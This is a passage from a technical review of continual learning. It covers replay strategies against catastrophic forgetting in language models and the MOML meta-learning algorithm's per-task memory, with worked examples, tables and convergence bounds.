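Thede and colleagues adapted Nemotron-Nano, a model with 12 billion parameters, to legal text and measured forgetting as the increase in loss on held-out general text. Compared with a fixed replay share of 10%, Replay on Demand learned the legal text equally well and reduced forgetting from 0.125 to 0.071. The average drop on general benchmarks shrank from 6.7 points to 4.9. In a German version of the experiment, the replay share under Replay on Demand settled at 24% overall without anyone setting it, and the replay went mainly to the categories of text the model would otherwise have forgotten most. With a fixed share of 32%, on average 78%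 of the difference in forgetting between categories seen without replay remained, compared with 39% with Replay on Demand.

These comparisons hold the number of training tokens equal, which somewhat favors the method because it also has to train the specialist model beforehand and run the current model over twice as many passages as it trains on. But finding a good fixed share also takes several training runs, and the best share differed between the legal and the German text.

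### When to replay

FOREVER keeps its buffer at 2% and changes the timing of replay. Feng and colleagues measured how fast the loss on old tasks rises while the model learns a new one. The loss rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps, but by 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. Replay should therefore help more early in a task, while the weights are changing quickly.

The method measures time by the distance the weights have travelled. If Δ_t is the length of the update at step t, elapsed time is the sum of all Δ_t since the task began. One "day" is the distance covered in the first 24 steps, and replay happens on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on, a pattern borrowed from research on human memory. A schedule that counted training steps instead of distance scored 41.3, compared with 42.5 for the full method.

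Feng and colleagues also compared schedules with the same total amount of replay. In the table, backward transfer is the average change in an old task's score from when the model learned it to the end of training, so a more negative number means more forgetting.

| Days on which replay takes place | Average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, … | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 42.3 | −2.6 |
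| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 41.5 | −3.2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, … | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 (widest gaps first) | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Early replay clearly helps here, although the table covers one small model and one task order. The evidence for the human schedule in particular is very weak. Simple doubling gave almost the same average score and slightly less forgetting than the human schedule, which Feng and colleagues call "a more refined spacing pattern".

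FOREVER also uses a penalty during each replay session to hold the weights near their values from the end of the previous task, so it stores one old set of parameters along with its examples. Removing the penalty lowered the average score to 39.9, a bigger drop than switching to evenly spaced replay caused.

Another option is to finish the new task first and then return to the old ones. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) show theoretically, in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, that this works better than mixing old and new tasks when the tasks are dissimilar. They propose mixing in the old tasks that resemble the new one and revisiting the others later. When Feng and colleagues left all replay to the end of each task, the average score was 40.9, the same as with even spacing, but backward transfer was −6.9. The model must have learned each new task better and then forgotten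 more of it.

Task order also matters, even when a system replays all past data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that, in this setting, learning the tasks with the strongest signal first can help prevent forgetting.

### Replay without stored examples

A language model can produce text that resembles its training data, so it may be able to generate its own replay examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the current model and used it to generate problems and answers from the earlier tasks, so they stored no examples. Mixing these problems into training prevented any forgetting, whereas ordinary training made accuracy on the old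 tasks collapse with each new task.

They then trained a model of 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The total loss was the mathematics loss plus ten times a replay loss. The replay loss was either the usual loss for predicting the next token or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. The KL penalty gave the least forgetting, and it worked about as well on generated text as on the real web text. LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices, learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

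On text x that the frozen copy generates, the two replay losses are nearly the same thing. If p_old(x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to x, and p_θ(x) the probability under the model in training, then

KL = E[log p_old(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)],

where E is the average over generated texts. The first term does not depend on θ. The second is the next-token loss, so both losses have the same gradient on average. The KL penalty is less noisy because it uses the copy's probabilities for every possible next token, and not only the token that the copy happened to produce.

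Self-generated replay is hard to classify as storing examples or storing parameters. It is replay because the model trains on examples of old tasks, but it has no episodic memory, since only parameters survive from those tasks. It seems best to class it as a parameter memory that works like a buffer. The frozen copy supplies inputs and outputs, and the current model computes a fresh gradient on them, as it would on stored examples. The method needs a model that can generate its own inputs. The two-weight model could not have replaced its buffer this way, because it turns inputs into outputs and cannot produce the input (1, 1).

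One frozen copy covers all the earlier tasks. But by the fourth task, that copy has learned the first task partly from generated problems, and any errors could build up over a longer sequence. Four easy tasks are too few to show whether they do.

Replay of either kind also fails when the model is full. Marek and colleagues put the capacity of language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They trained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish with the KL penalty. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. A model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, and with a strong penalty such models never reached the target loss in Spanish. This could be a practical problem, because developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal for their size, since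 small models are cheap to run.

When there is enough space to store examples, replay also shortens training. A low learning rate reduces forgetting without replay, but it needs proportionally more steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could train at a high learning rate with little forgetting.

Developers already combine generated and original data for replay. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. About 22% of the training samples were replay material, drawn from the model's own outputs and its published post-training data. Accuracy on a small Welsh test rose from 54% to 72%, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed about the same (93.6% before, 94.0% after). These figures compare the new model with the original, so we can't tell from them how much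 of the retention came from replay and how much from a low learning rate.

### How a few stored examples can increase forgetting

Replaying too few examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none, even without overfitting. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models whose tasks all share an exact solution, measuring forgetting as the average squared error on the earlier tasks at the end of training.

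A simplified version of their construction has three weights, all starting at zero. Each of the ten old tasks contains example A, the input (1, 0, 0) with target 0. The tenth also contains example B, the input (1, 1, 1) with target 0. The starting weights already solve all ten tasks. The new task has a single example, the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. Gradient descent moves to the nearest weights that fit the examples it trains on.

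| Replayed with the new task | Final weights | Error on A | Error on B | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A and B | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, training on the new task causes errors only on B, which is in just one of the ten old tasks. Replaying B corrects those errors but changes the first weight, which the model also uses for A, and A is in all ten. As the number of old tasks grows, forgetting without replay shrinks toward zero, while forgetting with B replayed stays at 0.25. Replaying both examples removes the problem.

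This case depends on an unlucky choice, since A is in every old task and a buffer filled at random would probably contain it. But Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. This happens because of each task's free directions, which are the directions in which the weights can move without changing the task's outputs. Forgetting is largest when the free directions of two tasks are 45 degrees apart, and small when they almost coincide or are almost perpendicular. In the construction, they almost coincide at first. Each replayed example removes some of the new task's free directions, and the remaining ones lie slightly closer to 45 degrees from the old task's. If the angle starts above 45 degrees, replay cannot increase forgetting on average.

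Replay can also increase forgetting in neural networks. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a small network to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, and replaying even a few images helped. When the first task was 0 against 6 and the second was 1 against 7, replaying two images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. They suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that the boundary between them is sensitive to which images the buffer contains.

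So the danger is mainly in very small buffers. Overfitting is also a threat there, though Chaudhry and colleagues found that new data usually limit it. But according to a review by Mahdaviyeh and colleagues, Verwimp and colleagues found in 2021 that replay keeps the network where the loss on old tasks is low but can move it toward an unstable part of that region, which affects how well it generalizes.

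A fixed-size buffer falls into this range as tasks accumulate. With 1,000 places and ten classes per task, it holds ten examples per class after ten tasks and one after a hundred. Keeping a fixed number per task avoids this dilution, but long sequences remain difficult. Feng and colleagues combined two 15-task benchmarks into a single sequence of 30 and still kept 2% of each task's data. FOREVER's average score was 27.9, compared with about 56 on the two benchmarks separately. In their results, backward transfer explains only about seven of the 28 points lost, so the rest must come from tasks that the model learned less well in the first place, although Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulated forgetting.

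Choosing examples carefully might make a small buffer more effective. In Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' test with digits rotated by 45 degrees, replaying a single image of a 4 reduced forgetting by about three percentage points, while a single 5 made almost no difference. In *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning*, Wan, Ren and colleagues (2025) recommend examples at a moderate angle to the prototype of their class, neither the most typical nor the strangest. But random selection is hard to beat. In preliminary tests by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, it did better than selecting surprising examples or examples that the model tends to forget.

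### When the old data are missing or cover the wrong things

The original data are often unavailable because companies seldom publish what they trained a model on. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also lists privacy among the unresolved problems of keeping old samples. A developer without the original data can instead replay text generated by the model or someone else's data.

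Replaying substitute data can make forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not released Llama's training data, so they replayed text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. With the ordinary next-token loss, this caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was now learning two new distributions instead of one. With the KL penalty, the same text removed almost all the forgetting, because the penalty only discourages changes in the model's predictions, whatever the text. Text generated by Llama worked equally well with the KL penalty.

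Thede and colleagues got better results with substitute data. They adapted Qwen3.5, whose training data are also unavailable, and replayed Nemotron's data with the next-token loss. On legal text, Replay on Demand cut the drop on general benchmarks by 60% compared with no replay. Its scoring rule may explain the difference. A passage that Qwen never predicted well, and predicts no worse now, scores zero and stays out of the batch. The model therefore trains mostly on passages it used to predict better, whereas the model in Marek and colleagues' experiment also trained on unfamiliar text. The scoring rule is probably not the whole explanation, since larger fixed shares of the same data also reduced forgetting as measured by loss.

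Even so, the advantage over fixed replay was smaller on benchmarks than on held-out text. Thede and colleagues think that the loss on Nemotron's data is a poor guide to the abilities that the benchmarks test in Qwen. If an ability hardly affects the loss on the replayed text, the model can lose it without raising any score, so the system will not replay anything to restore it. Drayson chose the prompts by ability, which works for abilities the developer thought to list. They were used to generate chat, instruction-following and reasoning examples because the new model had to keep those skills.

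## Stored per-task models in meta-learning: the MOML algorithm

Missing old data is a problem for replay but not for MOML, which draws fresh examples from a task each time it trains on it. But MOML can draw only a few examples at once, and the noise in a small sample does more harm in MAML than in ordinary training. MOML stores a model for each task to reduce that harm.

### How a small sample biases the outer gradient

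In ordinary gradient descent, a small sample gives a noisy gradient that is still right on average, and over many small steps the errors largely cancel. MAML loses this advantage because it uses one noisy gradient to choose the point at which it computes another.

Let v_i = w − α∇L_i(w) be the personalized model that an exact inner step would reach for task i. The system estimates v_i from K examples, and its estimate v̂_i equals v_i on average. The outer step needs the gradient of the task's loss at v_i, but the system computes it at v̂_i. Unless that gradient is a linear function of the parameters, the result is generally wrong even on average.

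Suppose the true personalized model is the single number 1, and the gradient of the task's loss at a point u is u³. (The example omits the other factor in the outer gradient, I − α∇²L_i(w), because it does not affect the argument.) The estimate of the model is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so its average is 1 and its variance is 0.25. The gradient at the estimate is then 0.125 or 3.375, which averages 1.75, although the true gradient is 1. Averaging the gradient over a thousand steps brings the result closer to 1.75, not to 1.

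*Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (He and Kasiviswanathan, 2023) uses a Taylor expansion to explain the excess. To leading order, the bias is half the second derivative of the gradient function times the variance of the estimate, which in the example is ½ × 6 × 0.25 = 0.75. A larger sample reduces the variance and therefore the bias. If the gradient is linear, its second derivative is zero and there is no bias. The two losses in the one-parameter MAML example, ½(w + 1)² and ½(w − 1)², have linear gradients, so small samples would not bias MAML there.

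For general losses, Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the bias is at most αLσ/√K, where σ measures the noise in the gradient from a single example and L limits how fast the gradient can change from one point to another. With K fixed, they guarantee only that training brings the gradient of F down to a level of order σ/√K. Guaranteeing a level ε requires K to grow like 1/ε², so ε = 0.01 requires something like 10,000 examples per task at every step, ignoring constants.

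Liu (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, found the same bias when the tasks are reinforcement-learning problems, along with a second bias that comes from computing second derivatives automatically.

Whether the bias is an error depends on how people will use the meta-model. The objective F assumes that a new task comes with enough data for an exact inner step. Fallah and colleagues also define a second objective, which measures how well the model does on average after adapting to a random sample from the new task. If the samples are the same size in training and in use, differentiating through the noisy inner step gives an unbiased estimate of this second objective's gradient. In the example, 1.75 would then be the right answer.

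MOML is designed to optimize F. This makes sense if the system will later have more data per task than it can process in one training step, but it is less obviously right if the system will always have to adapt from five examples.

### One training step, line by line

MOML v1, the basic version of the algorithm, stores a model u_i for each of the n tasks. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw B of the n tasks at random.
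2. For each of them, draw K examples and use them to estimate an inner step from the meta-model: v̂_i = w − α∇L_i(w).
3. Mix the result into the stored model: u_i ← (1 − β)u_i + βv̂_i.
4. Draw fresh examples from the same tasks and estimate the outer gradient at the stored models: Δ = (1/B) Σ (I − α∇²L_i(w)) ∇L_i(u_i), where the sum runs over the B tasks.
5. Update the meta-model: w ← w − ηΔ.

The stored models of the other n − B tasks do not change. When the system draws a task for the first time, it has no stored model to mix with v̂_i, so it sets u_i to v̂_i. With β = 1, the third line overwrites the stored model completely, and the algorithm reduces to MAML.

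The memory only changes the point at which the system computes ∇L_i in the fourth line. The system still computes the second derivatives at the current meta-model w. Fallah and colleagues showed that leaving them out, a common way to save computing time, creates a separate error that larger samples do not remove. Every estimate in the step also requires data from the task, so the step can use u_i only when those data are available, whereas a replay buffer can supply examples after the data are gone.

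Mixing makes the stored model less noisy than a single estimate. In the example, if w is fixed, the true personalized model stays at 1 while the system visits the task repeatedly. The latest estimate has weight β in the stored model, the one before it β(1 − β), the one before that β(1 − β)², and so on. After many visits, the variance of this weighted average settles at β/(2 − β) times the variance of a single estimate. Since the noise is symmetric, the expected outer gradient is 1 plus three times the stored model's variance.

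| β | Variance of the stored model | Expected outer gradient (true value 1) | Sample size with the same variance in MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MAML) | 0.25 | 1.75 | K |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 1.25 | 3K |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 1.04 | 19K |

A small β therefore has the same effect as a much larger sample, and the extra examples are ones the system processed on earlier visits. This holds only while w stays fixed.

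### When the stored model is out of date

Each training step changes w, and therefore the true personalized model for each task. MOML updates a task's stored model only when it next samples that task.

Suppose the stored model is correct at 1. While the task is absent, the other tasks move w so far that the true personalized model becomes 2. The system then draws the task again and gets a noise-free estimate, v̂_i = 2. With β = 0.5, the stored model becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The outer gradient is 3.375 at the stored model but 8 at the true one. If w then stays fixed, the next two visits bring the stored model to 1.75 and 1.875. With β = 0.1, the first visit moves it only to 1.1, and closing half the gap takes seven visits.

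MAML has no such lag. With the noise added back to the new estimate and β = 0.5, the expected outer gradient on the first visit after the absence is 9.5 for MAML and 3.66 for MOML. In this example, the memory does more harm than the noise would have. Whether the memory helps in a real training run depends on how far w moves between visits to a task, compared with the noise in a single estimate.

### The tracking error and the convergence result

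Wang and colleagues turn this trade-off into a bound. Their tracking error is the squared distance between a stored model u_i just after its update and the true personalized model v_i at that moment. If the system draws one of the n tasks uniformly at random at each step, the average tracking error over T steps is, for any β below 1, at most

nσ²/(βKT) + 16η²n²C/β² + βα²σ²/K,

where C is a constant that limits the average squared length of the outer gradient estimate.

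The first term comes from noise in the initial estimates and fades as training goes on. The second comes from the staleness of the stored models. An average of n steps pass between visits to a task, w moves a distance proportional to η in each step, and a small β makes the stored model slower to catch up. The third term is sampling noise. For MAML the bound is α²σ²/K, which only a larger sample can reduce. MOML's memory multiplies this bound by β.

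The step sizes follow from the bound. To bring the gradient of F down to ε, the tracking error must be of order ε². Setting β to order ε² takes care of the noise term even with K = 1. The staleness term then requires ηn/β to be of order ε, so for a given number of tasks η must be of order ε³. Training also has to run long enough for such small steps to add up, which takes about 1/(ηε²) of them, or n/ε⁵. With these settings, the theorem guarantees that a meta-model picked at random from the training run has an expected gradient norm of order ε. (The informal statement of the theorem prints the exponents of both step sizes with a minus sign. This is a misprint, as the detailed version shows.)

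*Biased Stochastic First-Order Methods for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2020) introduced BSGD, an earlier algorithm that is essentially MAML with a small outer step. The small step lets it work with a constant number of tasks at a time, but it still needs large samples from each. NASA, also from 2020, keeps running estimates as MOML does, but must update them for all n tasks at every step. The table omits constants, and the methods rely on somewhat different assumptions.

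| Method | Tasks per step | Examples per task at each step | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | all n | 1/ε² | n/ε⁴ |
| BSGD | constant | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ |
| NASA | all n | constant | n/ε⁴ |
| MOML | constant | constant | n/ε⁵ |

Of the four algorithms, only MOML can work with few tasks and few examples at each step, but it does not save data overall. NASA's total is lower by a factor of 1/ε. BSGD's total does not depend on the number of tasks, n, so it is lower than MOML's when n exceeds 1/ε (100 tasks for ε = 0.01).

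The theorem also assumes that gradients stay below a fixed size and that the system draws tasks uniformly at random, so every task keeps coming back. It does not cover a task that the system trains on for a while and then never draws again.

### Version 2 and LocalMOML

Wang and colleagues designed MOML v2 for losses whose gradients may grow without limit. It updates every stored model at every step. If p_i is the probability of drawing task i, the rule is

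u_i ← (1 − β)u_i + βw + (β/p_i)(v̂_i − w) if the system draws task i,

u_i ← (1 − β)u_i + βw if it does not.

The difference v̂_i − w is the correction that turns the meta-model into a personalized model. A task receives this correction only when the system draws that task, so the rule divides the correction by p_i to make up for the steps when the task isn't drawn. On average, each stored model then moves toward its own v̂_i at every step. The number of steps in the guarantee again grows like 1/ε⁵, with constant sample sizes.

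When a task is not drawn, version 1 leaves its stored model unchanged, while version 2 moves it toward the current meta-model w. With β = 0.1, after twenty steps without a draw, the stored model in version 2 is only 12% its old value, and the rest comes from recent values of w.

Version 2 also takes longer to run because it updates n models instead of B, and it divides by a small probability, which magnifies the noise in v̂_i by a factor of about eight with 25 tasks and three draws per step. In *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (2022), Wang and Yang, who both also worked on MOML, criticized the same two problems in an earlier algorithm with a similar rule. Wang and colleagues themselves regard version 2 as mainly of theoretical interest because choosing its step size requires additional tasks and samples at every step.

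LocalMOML is a version for federated learning, in which many devices or institutions (the clients) train a model together without sharing their data. Each client has its own task. In every round, the server sends the meta-model w to the selected clients. Each of them takes H training steps on its own data, using the rule of version 1 to update its copy of w and its stored model u_i. The clients keep their stored models and return their copies of w, which the server averages into the new meta-model.

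If only some clients take part in a round, each participant starts by computing a new stored model from the current w and discarding any old one. This removes the staleness between rounds, but the memory then lasts for only H steps. If all clients take part in every round, as a handful of hospitals might, they keep their stored models from one round to the next.

Restarting the memory lets LocalMOML handle any number of tasks, even an infinite stream, because it needs to store models only for the tasks in the current round. In theory, it needs about 1/ε⁶ examples and 1/ε⁴ rounds of communication, whatever the number of clients. Per-FedAvg, the federated form of MAML, corresponds to β = 1 and needs about 1/ε⁷ examples for the same number of rounds.

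### Experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested the algorithms on fitting sine waves. The 25 training tasks combined five amplitudes with five phases, and the model was a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units. Each algorithm drew three tasks per step, except NASA, which used all 25. To test a meta-model, they adapted it to five new sine waves, with ten examples and ten gradient steps for each, and measured the error on 100 further points. The table shows averages over five runs.

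| Method | Test error, K = 1 | Test error, K = 3 | Milliseconds per step, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.889 | 0.321 | 1.7 |
| NASA | 0.361 | 0.214 | 17.5 |
| MOML v1 | 0.291 | 0.196 | 2.2 |
| MOML v2 | 0.448 | 0.268 | 7.9 |
| LocalMOML | 0.462 | 0.170 | 2.6 |

With one example per task, MOML v1 had a third of MAML's error and took only slightly longer per step. Its error was also slightly lower than MAML's with three examples per task. The gap between MAML and the other methods narrowed with three examples, as expected if the memory makes up for small samples. MOML v2 was slower and less accurate than v1. The gradients stayed well within bounds during training, so the problem that v2 addresses did not occur. Reptile, the algorithm behind meta-experience replay, had errors above 1.1 with either sample size.

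The advantage was small on images. The tests used one-shot classification, in which the system sees one labelled example of each class in a new task. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, MAML reached 44.3% accuracy and MOML v1 reached 46.4% with 20 classes per task. Each figure varied by about 1.3 points over only three runs, so the ranges overlap. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs, MAML scored 40.2% with five classes per task, and no method scored above 41%.

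The federated results are more convincing. Wang and colleagues divided three image datasets among 50 simulated clients, each with a different mixture of classes, and ran the clients on four GPUs. With one client per GPU in each round and ten local steps, LocalMOML reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 52.6% for Per-FedAvg. It led by three to four points on this dataset in all four settings tested. It led by one to two and a half points on CIFAR-10, an easier set of photographs, and there was almost no difference on handwritten digits.

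All of these tests measure a model's performance on a task after it has adapted using data from that task, so they don't show how well it performs an old task once training has moved on to others.

### Doubts about where the gain comes from

The theory may not explain these gains. It requires β to shrink like ε², but in the experiments values of 0.3 and 0.5 worked well for MOML v1 and LocalMOML, and Wang and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default. With w held fixed, a memory with these values is equivalent to using a sample three to six times as large, which helps but does not eliminate the bias.

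The inner step size α, which was 0.01 for the sine waves and 0.001 in the federated experiments, raises a bigger doubt. The noise in v̂_i is α times the noise in the gradient, so for smooth losses the bias shrinks like α². He and Kasiviswanathan also trained MAML on sine waves with α = 0.01, using ten examples at a time, and found that correcting the bias made almost no difference, which they attributed to the small α.

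Very small samples might still be a problem. With the same α and a budget of ten million examples, *Biased Stochastic First-Order Methods for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* reports final losses of 0.51, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.36 for inner samples of 5, 10, 20 and 100. Samples of 5 gave a higher loss than samples of 20, even though smaller samples allow more steps within the same budget. But small samples can make training both noisier and more biased, and these figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

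When α is this small, v̂_i lies close to w, and u_i is little more than an average of the meta-models at the last few visits. In the sine experiment, a task waited about eight steps between visits, and the candidates for the outer step size η ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. At η = 0.01, an outer step is about as long as an inner step if the gradients are of similar length. The meta-model may therefore have moved further between visits than the inner step moved it. If so, much of the gain could come from computing gradients at an average of recent weights, which can steady noisy training by itself. An experiment that averaged w in the same way, without a separate model for each task, could show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

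### Later work on bias and staleness

Correcting the bias does not require a memory. He and Kasiviswanathan draw two samples from a task, which give two estimates a and b of the personalized model, and combine three gradients:

2∇L_i((a + b)/2) − ½(∇L_i(a) + ∇L_i(b)).

In the example, a and b are equal half the time, and the formula then gives the ordinary gradient of 0.125 or 3.375. When they differ, it gives 2 × 1 − 1.75 = 0.25. The average over the four equally likely cases is exactly 1. For other losses some bias remains, but it shrinks like 1/K² rather than 1/K. The method needs about 1/ε^4.5 examples in total, compared with 1/ε⁶ for BSGD. It stores nothing between steps, so it has no saved values that can become outdated. However, it assumes smoother losses, and K still has to grow as ε shrinks, though only like 1/√ε.

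*EMO* (Du, Shen and colleagues, 2023) puts a memory into the inner step instead. It stores gradients from earlier training tasks, each with a numerical summary of the task it came from. When a new task arrives with few examples, EMO looks up the most similar stored tasks and combines their gradients with the new task's gradient. An old gradient can still be useful here because it only has to indicate a direction for a similar task, whereas in the two-weight model a gradient stored at the end of task A was useless for protecting that task.

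Wang and Yang apply the memory rule of MOML v1 to a wider class of problems, in which each of n terms is a nonlinear function of an average that the system can only estimate from samples. Their algorithm, SOX, also keeps a running average of the outer gradient, which reduces the total from n/ε⁵ to n/ε⁴. In applications such as ranking, the memory can hold just one or two numbers for each training example, which takes far less space than a set of whole networks.

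Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization via Multi-block-Single-probe Estimator*, tackle staleness directly. In MOML's notation, their rule for a drawn task is

u_i ← (1 − β)u_i + βv̂_i(w) + γ(v̂_i(w) − v̂_i(w′)),

where w′ is the meta-model from one step earlier and both estimates in the last bracket use the same examples. That bracket measures how far the personalized model has moved in the latest step. The multiplier is γ = (n − B)/(B(1 − β)) + (1 − β), which for small β is close to n/B, the average number of steps between visits. In effect, the rule assumes that the steps the task missed were like the latest one.

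In an example with ten tasks, one draw per step and β = 0.01, γ is about 10. The true personalized model has risen by 0.1 per step, from 1 at the last visit to 2 now. Without noise, MOML's rule moves the stored model from 1 to 1.01, and the corrected rule moves it to 2.02. The correction reduces the total number of examples to n/ε³, and Jiang and colleagues note that no method can improve on the power of ε in general. They also prove that when the outer gradients are linear, the best choice is β = 1, which means no memory. They tested the method by training classifiers to rank positive examples above negative ones, so its value for MAML is still an open question.

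The correction works less well when the movement is uneven. If w moved early in the task's absence and then stopped, the latest change is zero and the stored model stays near 1.01. The system also corrects a stored model only when it draws that task, so the model of a task that never returns is never corrected.

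## Does a memory of per-task models prevent forgetting?

MOML keeps a task's stored model after the task stops appearing, but that does not mean it still uses the model. The argument that this memory does not protect an absent task from being forgotten has three premises.

A memory protects an old task from being forgotten only if it changes the shared parameters in a way that helps that task, or if the system retrieves the memory to perform the task.

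MOML updates the shared parameters using only the tasks it samples at the current step, and it needs fresh examples from each of them.

Premise 3: MOML never retrieves a stored model to perform a task.

Conclusion: The stored model of an absent task does nothing to protect that task.

The first premise holds because performance on an old task depends only on the parameters the system uses for it at test time. Replay improves the shared parameters for the old task by adding that task's gradient to the updates. A system with a separate network for each task instead retrieves the network for the old task.

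The second premise follows from the outer gradient, which sums only over the drawn tasks and uses a stored model only as the point at which to compute a gradient on new examples. Version 2 draws one batch of tasks to refresh the stored models and a separate batch for the outer gradient, so a stored model can affect the meta-model at a step when the system did not refresh it. The task still has to supply new examples at that step.

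The third premise describes how Wang and colleagues use the algorithm. Their tests adapt the meta-model to each task instead. The sine-wave and one-shot image tests used new tasks, so the memory held no models for them. The federated tests used the same clients as in training, but still fine-tuned the meta-model on each client's data.

### A task that never returns

We can check the conclusion on the one-parameter MAML example. Task 1 has loss ½(w + 1)², task 2 has loss ½(w − 1)², and α = 0.5. While MOML draws both tasks equally often, the meta-model settles around w = 0 and the stored models around u₁ = −0.5 and u₂ = 0.5. When task 1 stops appearing, every outer gradient comes from task 2, so w moves to 1, which solves task 2 exactly. The table shows how the loss on task 1 changes.

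| | Meta-model w | Loss of w | Loss of w after one inner step on task 1 | Loss of stored model u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks still drawn | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Task 1 gone, version 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Task 1 gone, version 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 |

The meta-model's loss on task 1 has quadrupled. Its loss after an inner step with new data from task 1 has also quadrupled, so the meta-model has become a worse starting point for relearning the task.

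In version 1, u₁ stays at −0.5 and no update uses it. In version 2, u₁ drifts toward the meta-model. The last row assumes β = 0.1 and 20 steps with w already at 1. After those steps, the old value has only 12% of the weight in u₁, and u₁ is 0.82, close to the solution of task 2. LocalMOML discards its stored models after each round unless every client takes part in every round, in which case no task is ever absent.

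The theory of version 2 has the same limit. The number of training steps in its guarantee is proportional to 1/p − 1, where p is the probability of drawing the rarest task. This factor is 99 if the rarest task is drawn 1% of the time and 999 if it is drawn 0.1% of the time, and there is no guarantee if p is zero.

Wang and colleagues did not test MOML on tasks that stop appearing, but Yap, Ritter and Barber (2020) ran a relevant experiment on MAML, which is MOML with β = 1. In *Addressing Catastrophic Forgetting in Few-Shot Problems*, they trained MAML on image datasets of handwritten characters, then sketches, then photographs. They measured accuracy on new classes from each dataset, after adapting the model to one example per class. When training moved on to the photographs, accuracy fell noticeably on the characters and the sketches. When they ran MAML again on all the data so far, it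 did well on the old datasets too.

In a second experiment, all the tasks came from the character dataset, with different alphabets arriving one after another. MAML got better at new alphabets over time, even though it trained only on the latest task. A meta-model therefore doesn't need old data if the new tasks are similar enough to the old ones. A memory of per-task models can't explain this improvement, because MAML doesn't have one.

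### Could the objective or the frozen model help?

MOML's training reaches a minimizer of its objective F only if all n tasks keep supplying data. F averages the loss over all the tasks, including those absent at the moment, so the old tasks still count toward F and its minimizer takes them into account. The convergence proof for version 1 assumes uniform drawing, which makes the drawn tasks a fair sample of all of them. Once task 1 stops appearing, training minimizes a different objective that leaves task 1 out. In the example, this doubles F from 0.125 to 0.25. Even a meta-model that minimized F would need data from the old task before it could perform it well, since the minimizer in the example, w = 0, solves neither task.

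The frozen model in version 1 provides a better objection. In the table, it has a loss of 0.125 on task 1, while the meta-model has a loss of 2. If a task label identified task 1 at test time, the system could run u₁, which would make the third premise false.

How much this would help depends on the inner step size α, which is 0.5 in the example. With the α = 0.01 used in the sine-wave tests, u₁ would be −0.01 and its loss on task 1 would be 0.49, barely better than the old meta-model's 0.5. Retrieving u₁ would mostly recover the old meta-model. Saving one copy of w would do the same for every task and take much less space than storing n models.

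So a frozen u₁ might be a usable backup, especially as a starting point for further adaptation. But Wang and colleagues don't use it that way, and they report no measure of forgetting that would show how well it works.

### What "suitable for continual learning" means

Wang and colleagues recommend MOML for continual learning because, unlike NASA, it can run when only a few tasks are available at each step. This advantage concerns access to tasks during training. It does not establish whether MOML forgets a task after that task last appears.

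*When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, a survey by Son, Lee and Kim (2023), describes reducing forgetting as the main goal of continual learning. The main test is how well the final model performs on all the tasks in the stream. By the survey's definitions, MOML as analyzed and tested is a meta-learning algorithm that needs only a few tasks at a time. The sequence of three datasets in Yap and colleagues' experiment belongs to another category, continual meta-learning, in which tasks arrive in a changing stream.

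### Swapping the memories

A lifelong learner that stores its old model but no examples cannot compute the old task's loss or its gradient. In the two-weight model, the weights at the end of task A are (1, 1). These weights would also solve a task with input (1, 0) and target 1, and many others, so they aren't enough to determine which changes would harm task A. The weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, but they are farther from the stored weights than (0, 1), where training ends when the model forgets task A. A stored model can still serve as an anchor or a source of target outputs, but both uses require more than the rule "compute the old gradient".

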